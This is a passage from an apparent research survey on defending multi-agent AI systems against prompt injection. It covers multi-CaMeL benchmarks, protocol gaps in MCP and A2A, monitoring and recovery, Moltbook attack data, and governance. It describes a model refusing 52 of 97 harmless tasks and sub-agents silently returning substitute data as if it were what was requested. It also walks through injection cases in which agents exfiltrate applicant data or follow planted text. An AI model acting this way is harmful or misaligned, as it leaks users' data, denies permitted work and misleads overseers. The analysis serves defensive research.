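| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The 12.9% average describes none of these models well. Nearly all of it comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are both old. Flash Lite's figure may be low partly because the model is not very capable. It completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, and an agent that cannot finish the user's task may not be able to finish the attacker's either.

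The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all of them boundary laundering. In one, a user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted the text of a web page into its request to the Slack agent, which followed an instruction in that text and sent a link to someone else.

The difference between nine successes and none is small but probably not due to luck. If the two settings were equally vulnerable and the successes independent, all nine would occur in a setting chosen in advance about once in 500 experiments. The records of the nine runs also show the failure multi-CaMeL was built to prevent. For any one model, zero successes in 949 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% on attacks like these.

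These were AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which were not written to exploit handovers between agents or get around multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, and the same caution applies to the 0.2%. An attacker who knew which agent would receive the planted text second could tailor it to that agent.

### What the protection costs

The researchers measured how many ordinary tasks each team completed on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, the industrial maintenance benchmark. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator directs four specialists, and a language model judges the results. The researchers left out 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that were impossible as written, often because the data they needed did not exist. Each group of figures gives the percentage of tasks completed with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

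| Model | AssetOpsBench (112 tasks) | MultiAgentDojo (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 / 67.0 / 67.9 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 / 82.1 / 79.5 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 / 64.3 / 48.2 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 / 55.4 / 50.9 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 / 20.5 / 26.8 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL as modest. This is fair for AssetOpsBench, where the average drop was 3.2 percentage points. On MultiAgentDojo it was about 8.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer tasks. Compared with no CaMeL at all, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of about 25 points on AssetOpsBench and 32 on MultiAgentDojo.

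Stronger models generally lost less, with some exceptions. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, which makes its results hard to interpret. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

Many failures come from planning before seeing any data, as they do for a single CaMeL agent. Teams of agents also fail in a way that is harder to notice. On AssetOpsBench, a sub-agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The parent's program, written before the answer arrived, then used this data as if it were the data requested.

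A task can also be counted as complete when the work is poor. In the multi-CaMeL run that the paper presents as a success on the website task, the planning model could not read the websites, so it wrote the feedback in advance. It praised the "clean design" of a page whose legitimate text was two short sentences, one of which gave an email address.

### Is 0.2% already small enough?

A company could reasonably argue that giving each agent CaMeL is sufficient. On MultiAgentDojo, this cut the number of successful attacks from roughly 610 to about nine, and multi-CaMeL added further protection but reduced the amount of useful work completed. For GPT-5.5, the benchmark provides no security reason to use either version, since no attack succeeded even without them.

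Naik and colleagues give a reason to worry about such small rates. They calculate that if one query in 500 leaks data, which is also 0.2%, a company of 100 people could have a leak within five days. The calculation works if each person makes one query a day and every query encounters the planted text. Even then, the chance of at least one leak within five days is 63% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰), and it takes about 15 days to reach 95%. Most real queries would not touch a poisoned record, so a leak would usually take longer, but waiting takes no effort from the attacker.

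An average over many kinds of task is also a poor guide to the risk in a particular workflow. Laundering requires one agent's findings to go into another agent's instructions. A company whose agents only answer questions may have hardly any risk from it, whereas one whose agents read incoming mail and delegate the resulting work is constantly exposed. For the second company, the 0.2% measured with fixed attacks probably understates the danger, and multi-CaMeL's guarantee is worth more than the nine prevented attacks suggest.

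### Safe capabilities that combine into a forbidden one

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves a similar-sounding conclusion by a different method. It represents an agent as a set of capabilities, with rules for how capabilities combine to produce others. A set is safe if applying all the rules never produces a forbidden capability.

The counterexample needs only three capabilities, of which *u*₁ and *u*₂ are harmless and *f* is forbidden. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe, but a team with both can reach *f*. For instance, *u*₁ could be reading the payroll, *u*₂ emailing outsiders, and *f* sending the payroll to outsiders.

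This proves only that some combinations of safe agents are unsafe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied the combination of privileges for decades. The more useful result is a test for teams, based on a list of every minimal combination of capabilities that leads to something forbidden. A team is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of the listed combinations. Checking a team against the list is quick, but compiling a complete list can be impractical for a large system.

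Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections had at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common in ordinary work, but the figure does not measure whether the resulting combinations are dangerous. Spera has a provisional patent on the methods and had not yet completed planned checks on two other collections.

Applying Meta's Rule of Two to each agent separately is a simple case of the same problem. In the job applicant team, the database agent handles untrusted entries and private data but cannot contact outsiders. The notification agent can contact outsiders but has no private data of its own. Each agent satisfies the rule, but the team has all three properties that the rule forbids in combination, so a designer has to apply the rule to the whole team.

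Spera's proof is about what a team can do, even without an attacker or injected text, while boundary laundering is about who directs those abilities. Spera's test would flag the job applicant team with or without multi-CaMeL, because the team can always send applicant data outside. Multi-CaMeL keeps that ability so that the user can ask for it, but stops planted text from adding it as a step. A team that never needs to email outsiders would be better off without the email tool.

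### Guarantees that survive combination

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) examined which confidentiality properties still hold when systems are connected. Several held when one system fed another in a line, but fewer held when outputs could return as inputs. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) later showed that two systems could each satisfy a condition that several practical security tools enforce and still be insecure when run together. McLean also identified properties that held under both kinds of connection, so designers should choose a guarantee that holds for the connections they plan to make.

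*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) applies an established method to agents. Each component declares what it assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, which labels it preserves and which changes it may make. A combination is acceptable only if each component's guarantees satisfy the next component's assumptions. In the job applicant team, the notification agent assumed that its whole request was trusted, but the orchestrator did not guarantee this. Multi-CaMeL adds that guarantee.

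Labels can also disappear elsewhere. Zheng and Yang describe a policy check that approves a payment to a merchant's alias, which another component then converts into a bank account number. If that component substitutes the attacker's account, the payment may still pass a later check because its type is approved and its signature is valid. Their prototype requires separate evidence that the account belongs to the alias. It allowed no harm in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best incomplete design they compared it with failed in 65.6%. Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, wrote the faults and the checks themselves, so the tests confirm that the prototype enforces its own rules but provide little evidence about attacks in real use.

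Multi-CaMeL's guarantee likewise depends on software the child does not control, because the parent's interpreter must keep tool results out of the message. Within one company, the same team can install that interpreter everywhere. When a request comes from another company's agent, the receiving agent cannot tell from the text whether the sender kept tool results out, and a signature would prove only who sent the request.

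## The platform layer: identity, messages and shared infrastructure

Infrastructure that several agents share can help establish who sent a message, on whose authority, and what the sender had been reading, none of which can be established from the message's wording. It can also do things that no agent could do alone, such as counting how many agents received the same passage or cancelling every credential that a hijacked agent handed on. The table applies the main functions to the job applicant team, in which a planted database entry led the notification agent to email applicants' details to an outsider.

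| Function | What it could do for the job applicant team |
|---|---|
| Admission and identity | Keep out an impostor posing as the notification agent |
| Signed messages | Confirm that a request came from the orchestrator and that nobody changed it on the way |
| Provenance | Record that part of the request came from the applicant database |
| Gateway | Block emails to outside addresses, whichever agent tries to send them |
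| Monitoring | Notice that a request for one Slack message also led to an email |
| Quarantine | Cut the notification agent off from the others |
| Revocation | Cancel its email credentials and any it has passed on |
| Recovery | Find and remove copies of the planted text in shared memory and files |

Several of these measures would not have stopped the first email. The orchestrator's signature would have been valid, because the orchestrator did send the request. Quarantine and revocation would have come too late, though they could have prevented a second email. The gateway could have stopped the first one if somebody had already written a rule about outside addresses.

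### What MCP and A2A provide at the end of 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. In August 2026 A2A joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation also hosts agentgateway, a proxy that routes, monitors and applies policies to agents' traffic.

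An MCP server can require an access token, a short-lived credential that sets out what its holder may do on that server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from accepting tokens meant for a different service or passing a client's token on to another service. Otherwise a thief could use one stolen token on several services, and the last service's log might record the wrong caller. But authorisation in MCP is optional (WorkOS, 2026), and many servers that use it don't check which service a token was meant for. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes.

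Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) describes the latest revision, from July 2026, in which each request carries labels naming the operation and the tool, so a gateway can route or limit calls without opening them. Servers must reject any request whose labels and contents disagree. Standard trace identifiers also let investigators follow one request through the logs of several programs. The rules on identity are looser. In the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients "SHOULD" identify themselves on each request, which in a standard is only a recommendation, and the name is whatever the client supplies.

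MCP's main gap for teams of agents is that its permissions cover one step at a time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a token links one client, one user's consent and one server, and that the server runs the call once the token is validated. The protocol does not cover a person delegating to an agent that delegates to another agent, and it has no ready way to audit or revoke authority along that chain.

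A2A handles the delegation itself. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and where to reach it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. An attacker can also hide an injection in the description, which goes directly into the context of any model choosing an agent. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, specifies how to sign a card and check the signature.

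Signatures are optional. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, notes that an agent's operator may sign its card and that clients should verify any signature they find. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains. Even if a signature is valid, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that owns the key. A2A has no standard registry for checking this, so Ghumare expects large users to build or buy their own.

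Neither protocol shows an agent at the end of a chain how much authority the person at the start intended to give. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that both also lack attestation, meaning evidence of what software an agent is running. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes checking that the current request is authentic from checking that the sender validly inherited the authority behind it. A2A agents can pass the authenticity check at every step without anyone checking whether that authority was validly inherited.

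### InterSAGE: permissions that can only shrink

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would fill these gaps without replacing MCP or A2A. A registry issues each agent a signed identity card containing an identifier, a public key and the maximum permissions the agent can ever have. The card also ties the agent to its developer, a digital fingerprint of its code, its operator and the environment it runs in. An attacker who takes over the operator's deployment therefore can't pass off different code as the original.

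When one agent delegates to another, it issues a child card. Two rules keep permissions from growing:

- child's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions
- permissions in a session = caller's permissions ∩ responder's permissions

In the job applicant team, the orchestrator could have limited the notification agent to Slack, because the user's task needed nothing else. The planted request for an email would then have failed, but a planted request for a second Slack message would still have succeeded, because the same permission covers both Slack messages.

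InterSAGE also keeps a signed log in which each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. Revoking an agent's card cancels every card descended from it. The registry can be a single service or a federation of several.

All this is still a proposal. The paper contains no tests, and Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs and performance measurements to later work. Their six threats include impersonation, excessive permissions and agents that deny their own actions, but not prompt injection. This omission matters because injected text enters through an agent's context and leaves its code unchanged, so a hijacked agent still matches its identity card. Protected software holds the private key, and the agent can only request signatures from it. This prevents an attacker from stealing the key, but a hijacked agent can still get its messages signed.

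### What a signature proves

Software signs a message by combining it with a private key that only the sender's side holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

Signing works well when the attacker sits between two honest parties. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) tested attacks that altered a model's reply on its way back to the agent. On AgentDojo, these got the attacker's tool call into the reply 72.5% of the time. Training the model to resist injection does not help, because the alteration happens after the model has answered. The defences on the agent's side examined the reply's content rather than its source. A signature from the model's provider would let the agent detect the change.

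A hijacked agent is harder to defend against because its messages carry valid signatures. Suppose a retrieval agent reads a company filing containing a planted instruction and repeats the instruction in its summary. The platform signs the summary, as it signs everything this agent sends. The receiving agent checks the signature and correctly concludes that the summary came from the retrieval agent and that nobody has altered it since. The check doesn't detect the instruction, because it was already in the summary when the platform signed it.

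In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy report that signing messages and recording their provenance cut successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They attribute this to the fact that injected instructions "cannot forge valid signatures". That is a good reason to expect signing to stop an outsider from inserting messages into the channel, but it does not fit their test, because their attacker controls documents and other content that the agents process, not the agents themselves. The poisoned messages should therefore have come from genuine agents, with valid signatures. One of the four attack routes they describe is a compromised agent putting instructions in its own output.

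Their explanation also doesn't account for the size of the drop. Paul and Nandy tested four routes equally often and credit the defence with preventing three of them. In the fourth, which had worked 28% of the time, one agent's long reply pushes the receiver's standing instructions out of its context. If the defence had stopped only the other three, the average success rate would have been 7% (28 ÷ 4). For the average to fall to 2.8%, the defence must also have made the fourth route less successful, even though an agent can send a long reply without forging a signature.

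The provenance record may explain much of the 2.8% result. Each message listed the agent that wrote it, the task it belonged to and the earlier contributors, so receivers could have rejected messages whose history did not fit. Alternatively, the test software may have inserted poisoned messages without having the sending agent sign them, in which case the test did not cover hijacked agents. The paper's description fits both explanations. Rerunning the test with each hijacked agent signing its own output, once with the provenance record and once without it, could settle the question. For now, the 2.8% applies to the whole package and is no reason to expect signatures alone to contain an injection.

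A provenance record can stop a hijacked agent only if it names the outside sources of a message as well as the agents that handled it. Ordinary software should write the record, because a deceived model might leave out the page that deceived it. The receiver also needs a rule for using the record, such as multi-CaMeL's ban on tool results in requests. Payments raise the same problem, as the title of *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on the payment protocol AP2, suggests. A valid signature on a purchase does not show what led the agent to choose it.

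### Watching the pattern of communication

A monitor on the message channel can track which agents contact which others, regardless of wording. Developers list the expected connections, and the monitor flags an unfamiliar recipient, a burst of messages or a step out of order. This can reveal an injection spreading from agent to agent even if each agent rewords it. The monitor would probably have missed the job applicant attack, in which every message took its usual path, unless it also tracked tool calls.

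Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put the monitor. A monitor beside an agent may have that agent's detailed history but can miss an attack that involves several agents, while a central monitor covers more of the system but relies on coarser logs. The monitor also has to act before the damage becomes irreversible. One system in their review, SAIGuard, predicts how a message would change the receiving agent and can intercept it before delivery. Other systems intervene only after detecting something suspicious.

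An agent can also do harm without disturbing the pattern, by giving a false answer to a legitimate question. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) addresses this by giving several agents the same subtask. A model converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and the system chooses the answer closest to a sufficiently large group of the others. This method withstood every attack in the paper's tests, including attacks tailored to it, whereas some attacks on existing ways of combining answers succeeded every time. It assumes that most of the agents are honest, so, like any vote, it can fail when they all read the same poisoned page.

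### Why stopping the spread is not enough

Suppose an agent reads a poisoned page on Monday and saves a note about it in shared memory. A second agent copies part of the note into its own configuration file. The first agent also gives a third agent a credential for the customer database and schedules a nightly task. On Tuesday, a monitor detects an anomaly and quarantines the first agent.

The first agent can no longer spread anything, but the note, the configuration file, the credential and the nightly task are still in place. They no longer depend on the first agent, and the second agent may restart the process when it next loads its configuration.

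Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish containment from recovery. To recover, the operator has to find everything derived from the injection, revoke the authority that agents passed on, repair the affected memory and files, and verify that the system is secure again. The first step may be the hardest, because agents reword what they read and a search for the planted text may find nothing. Restoring Sunday's backup would remove the changes but also two days of legitimate work, and it would not recall an email already sent.

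A better approach is to record the inputs to each note, file or credential when an agent creates it, so that the operator can later trace everything derived from it. Such records are rare even in research. Of the 20 evaluation works in the review that examined full traces of what agents did, only one reported an explicit graph of the dependencies between events.

InterSAGE's revocation would cancel the third agent's credential if the first agent had issued it as a child card, but it would leave the note in shared memory. Short-lived tokens also help because they expire even if everyone forgets about them, whereas memory files don't expire unless a developer sets an expiry date.

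### Moltbook: a platform open to strangers

Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in late January 2026 and is laid out like Reddit. Officially, people can post only through an agent. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grew from 149 agents on 30 January to more than 27,000 by 5 February. The site offers rare evidence of what happens when almost anyone can bring an agent to a shared platform.

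Its admission check was weak. An account had to pass a test meant to verify that it belonged to an agent, but people could solve the test by hand or with a language model and then post automatically (10a Labs, *When Agents Talk*, 2026). Two spam campaigns peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Zhang and colleagues found one operation that posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. Even a perfect test would not have prevented this, because one person can run any number of real agents. A platform has to know who is behind each account to limit such campaigns.

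Moltbook also had its own security failures. One agent published a working program that exploited a flaw in how the site handled votes. Rankings helped determine what agents saw, so exploiting the flaw could give a malicious post a larger audience. A scan of posts and comments found 572 strings that matched the format of secret keys for online services, though some may have been false matches.

Estimates of how many injections agents met there depend heavily on how injection is defined. Zhang and colleagues searched nine days of posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915. They classed 61.5% as "API injection", 31.9% as social engineering and only 3.7%, or about 590, as prompt injection. But another scan in the paper found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, a count that included standard injection phrases. The paper's main example of prompt injection is the program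 for exploiting the vote flaw, though such a program would not normally count as prompt injection.

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from seventeen days. The model labelled 18.28% as harmful, though most of these were manipulative rhetoric or abuse. The 1.48% of posts that it labelled malicious, which a security specialist reviewed by hand, are closer to embedded injections. They included attempts to steal credentials and to get agents to run commands on their users' computers or install untrusted add-ons. An agent that read 100 posts at random would have about a 77% chance of seeing at least one malicious post (1 − 0.9852¹⁰⁰). Neither study measured how often agents carried out the instructions.

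### Did persuasion work better than injection?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that social engineering on Moltbook "far outperforms" prompt injection, because social engineering posts were more numerous and attracted more attention. Posts containing attacks averaged 309 points, compared with 51 for other posts. The four highest-scoring posts on the site were all philosophical appeals for agents to free themselves from human control.

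The averages may overstate how well attack posts typically scored. Those four posts had about 2.77 million points in total. If the attack average includes them, as the paper's labels suggest, they account for more than half of the points attack posts received. The rest would average at most about 136 points, even if each of the 15,915 instances was a separate post. The voting system also had a known flaw, so a high score is weak evidence that many agents were persuaded.

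Agents went along with the attack in 4.9% of replies, warned about it or reported it in 7.5%, and discussed it as philosophy in 17.0%. These figures combine all kinds of attack, so we can't tell from them whether persuasion worked better than injection. The study does show that persuasion was common and got a lot of attention. That alone is a problem for the platform layer, because a persuasive post can come from a properly registered agent, through the normal channel, without requesting any forbidden action.

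Agents can influence one another without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a site like Moltbook for 25 days with 2,533 agents, each of which knew private details about an invented human user. Agents were much more likely to reveal such details after another agent had done so. The increase is given as eight times in the paper's abstract and 5.1 times in its introduction. Part of the effect may come from the topic, because some threads invite personal stories from everyone. In a separate test with adversarial posts, agents leaked details more than 37.8% of the time even when explicitly told to protect privacy. Checking identities and signatures would not have prevented any of these disclosures. A gateway could look for private details in outgoing posts, but deciding whether a disclosure is appropriate again requires a judgement about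 meaning.

### Central control and its border

A gateway or registry protects many agents at once, so its failure or misuse can affect all of them. A gateway that inspects messages can read every customer record that passes through it. Whoever runs a registry can cut off any agent, including a competitor's. Dividing the registry among several organisations would spread this power, but revoking an agent would then depend on every member acting promptly. Yang and colleagues found little research on attacks against shared controls, so the size of this risk is largely unknown.

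Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives the example of a shared proxy that connects many programs to an outside service under a single identity. Once a user has approved the proxy, the service may not ask again, and an attacker's program can use that approval to access the user's account. Because the shared identity keeps the service from telling the programs apart, the proxy has to record consent separately for each user and each program.

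A company can accept these risks on a platform it runs because it can inspect the logs and repair the memory. It loses both abilities when its agents hand work to another company's agents. *A2ABreak* (2026) examined whether A2A's rules are sufficient even if everyone follows them, and points out that the protocol hides each agent's internal workings from its clients by design. A company that sends customer data to a supplier's agent therefore can't check where the data goes next. If the company learns that the agent was hijacked, it can revoke the agent's credentials, which blocks new requests but doesn't delete existing copies of the data. It can't search the supplier's memory files for injected text or read the supplier's logs unless a contract or law gives it the right.

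## The governance layer: who must act, and with what powers

Contracts and laws can give a company powers that software cannot, such as the right to read a supplier's logs after an attack or to insist that the supplier test its agents beforehand. Which powers it has over an agent depends on who runs that agent. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their August 2026 study at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, therefore distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that interacting agents have in common:

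- One organisation governs every agent.
- Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, such as a marketplace.
- Agents meet on open infrastructure with no common authority.

In one of their examples, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the manager responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Nobody attacks the agent in this example, but an injection could exploit the same gap. For instance, text planted in a product description could persuade the agent to order a more expensive server than the company needs. The setting determines who can stop the order and who can reverse it.

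### One organisation governs every agent

In the simplest version of the purchase, the buyer runs a research agent that reads catalogues, a procurement agent that chooses a server and a payment agent that pays for it. A human salesperson takes the order. The buyer can apply any of the controls from the earlier sections without asking anyone. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand over information in fixed fields, such as product, quantity and price, rather than in free text, and that they recheck their authority before each consequential action.

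A check at payment would stop any order above $10,000, whether caused by a mistake or an injection, but an overpriced order for $9,000 would go through. Fixed fields leave an attacker less room to insert an instruction, but a field may still contain the product the attacker wanted.

If the buyer discovers the attack in time, it can also shut down the whole system. This is harder when agents can start other agents, because a sub-agent may keep running after its orchestrator has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to every sub-agent and giving sub-agents a time limit in case the signal fails.

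Their study discusses injections that spread between agents mainly in connection with shared environments, but companies that run all their own agents are also at risk. In both the ServiceNow attack and the theft of job applicants' details, one organisation controlled the agents involved.

The buyer cannot govern the supplier's systems. If the salesperson starts using an agent to answer messages, the buyer may not notice that it is now dealing with an agent outside its control. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce disclosure of an agent's use, and that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to identify humans.

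### Several organisations share rules

Now suppose the supplier openly uses a sales agent, and both companies trade on a marketplace whose terms bind them. The planted text arrives in a message from the sales agent, which may have picked it up elsewhere. No single party can apply all the controls that Reid and colleagues list for this situation:

- Each company can filter what its own agent reads and writes, have a model paraphrase messages, and keep its agent's permissions narrow.
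- The members can agree to attack the whole system together in tests, because probing one agent at a time does not reliably reveal whether an injection would spread.
- The marketplace operator can confine agents to monitored channels and tag data with its origin, so that the tag follows the data through every handoff.

The evidence for paraphrasing is mixed, since rewording weakened injections in the AgentWorm tests but helped disguise one in the OMNI-LEAK tests. Tags are more promising, but they protect the buyer only if its software acts on them.

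The marketplace can also require both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format, then delay the deal for a cooling-off period so the manager has a chance to notice the expensive server. After that, the seller may ship the hardware or hire subcontractors, and the buyer can cancel only through the marketplace's dispute process, which works at human speed.

An injection can also make an agent communicate outside the shared environment. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used an injection to make an OpenClaw agent accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A marketplace can't monitor that conversation or apply its dispute rules to it. Each company has to prevent this itself by limiting its agent to approved connections.

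### No common authority

On open infrastructure, the buyer's agent might find the seller in a public registry and use a volunteer-maintained tool to compare prices. The tool's operator does not know which agents use it. If an attacker compromises the tool, an instruction hidden among the prices can reach dozens of companies that have never dealt with one another.

Reid and colleagues describe two options for a company here. It can restrict its agent to a narrow task, such as collecting quotes for a person to consider, or give the agent more freedom and rely on voluntary schemes that help agents verify one another's identity and reputation. In both cases, the company should treat every counterparty and outside tool as untrusted. It can cap the agent's spending and number of actions, and decide in advance what behaviour will make it break off contact. Tool publishers could sign their releases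 and registries could withdraw compromised tools, but the company can't make them.

These limits reduce the buyer's losses but do not stop the spread. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a crash, and security teams already coordinate their responses to conventional attacks. No organisation can do the same for agents across unrelated platforms. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who interrupted a shared service might lack legal protection for doing so. A buyer who had paid a fraudulent seller could still go to court, but only after finding out who ran the seller's agent.

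### The EU AI Act and its delay

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main cybersecurity duty has not yet taken effect. Article 15 will require high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers will have to guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model produce errors. The article does not name prompt injection, though its general description seems to cover planted instructions. It contains no separate duty for agents that act on one another.

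The Act's high-risk category mainly covers listed uses, such as scoring job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. It would probably include a team of agents that ranks applicants, but not one that buys servers.

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 (law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028 (law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include Article 15. European standards bodies are still finishing the technical standards meant to help companies meet cybersecurity and other requirements. In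 mid-2026, some had recently been through public consultation and others were awaiting final approval (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

### Voluntary guidance

Most official guidance on agents is voluntary. Singapore's government issued its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. OWASP, a software-security foundation, lists the main risks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed prompt injection in a December 2025 post by David C.

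In the United States, the standards agency NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, a project outlined in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published ten practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses the same term.

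| Guidance | On injection | On agents acting on one another |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Lists hijacking of an agent's goals first, with a separate entry for poisoned memory | Separate entries for insecure messages between agents and for cascading failures |
| Singapore's framework | Limit each agent's tools and data before deployment; trace how untrusted data moves through the system | Test agents together as well as separately |
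| NCSC post | Limit the likelihood and damage of an attack; avoid uses where the remaining risk is intolerable | No separate advice |
| NIST control overlays | No controls for agents yet | Multi-agent use is one of five proposed topics |
| US incident practices | Narrow access, approved network destinations and rapid shutdown | Limit communication between agents to intended channels |

OWASP's list deals most directly with multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues recommend it, along with Singapore's framework, as guidance for governing single agents, but they also draw on it for a risk that arises between companies. Two companies may attach different meanings to a word such as "authorised", and an attacker could exploit the difference even if the companies' agents exchange information in fixed fields. A list of risks helps designers find omissions, but it doesn't specify how much protection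 a buyer should consider enough.

American guidance on multi-agent systems is still mostly at the planning stage. The only outline that NIST lists for its control overlays concerns predictive AI, which estimates outcomes rather than taking actions. In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, with answers due by 9 March (ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026)). NIST also supports industry-led standards through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* and has begun a series on agent identity that includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

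Limiting an agent's network access to approved destinations, as the US practices recommend, may not stop an attack. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted file could make it send confidential documents to an attacker. VentureBeat reports that the documents left through Anthropic's own service, which was an approved destination.

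### Disclosure of test results

A company choosing a model needs to know how often attacks on it succeed, but developers largely decide what to publish. VentureBeat compared the disclosures for three models that were current in early 2026. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were the most detailed. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2. Google reported that Gemini 3 resisted injection better than its earlier models but did not publish how often attacks still succeeded.

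A developer that discloses detailed results still chooses what to measure. Anthropic stopped reporting a figure for direct injection because it considers indirect injection the greater threat to companies. VentureBeat finds this reasonable but notes that it makes it harder to compare results between years. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results, though it did not think this created a significant risk. Outside tests, such as the March 2026 competition, reduce reliance on a developer's own choices.

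The AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing since August 2025. They must document the results for the regulator but don't have to publish attack success rates. Customers can demand more in a contract. VentureBeat advises them to ask for attack success rates by type of task and for repeated attempts, and to commission independent tests before deployment. A buyer whose agents will interact with a supplier's agents also needs results from testing the two together, which none of these disclosures provides.

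### Reporting an attack

A company that discovers an injection can warn others before it reaches them, but it has little reason to do so. Reid and colleagues describe real-world data on agent failures as scarce. Collections such as the AI Incident Database record harms that are already public, while companies tend not to share failures they find internally. If a spending limit had blocked the overpriced server, the attempt would probably never have appeared in such a database, even though a warning could have helped everyone else who used the same catalogue.

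NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes continuous sharing of safety information from formal reports to a government body. Both would be useful after a prompt injection. Other buyers of the affected product need a warning within hours, even if some details are wrong, while a regulator can wait for a fuller account, which may reveal a weakness common to many products.

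Formal reporting duties could miss many injections. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty depends on the definition of high-risk systems, which doesn't take effect for listed uses until December 2027. The EU's general data protection law already covers some cases. A company that leaks applicants' personal details normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, and a supplier that handles the data for the company must tell it without undue delay. An injection that only causes an overpriced purchase triggers neither law's reporting duties.

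The US practices have a different gap. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. A footnote treats actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so an injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition usefully separates hijacked agents from those that go wrong on their own, and a hijacked agent can still cause an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

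But the distinction may be hard to apply to a team of agents. An agent might send company data to a stranger because another agent asked it to. Investigators could then tell whether an attacker was behind the request only if the logs record what the other agent had read.

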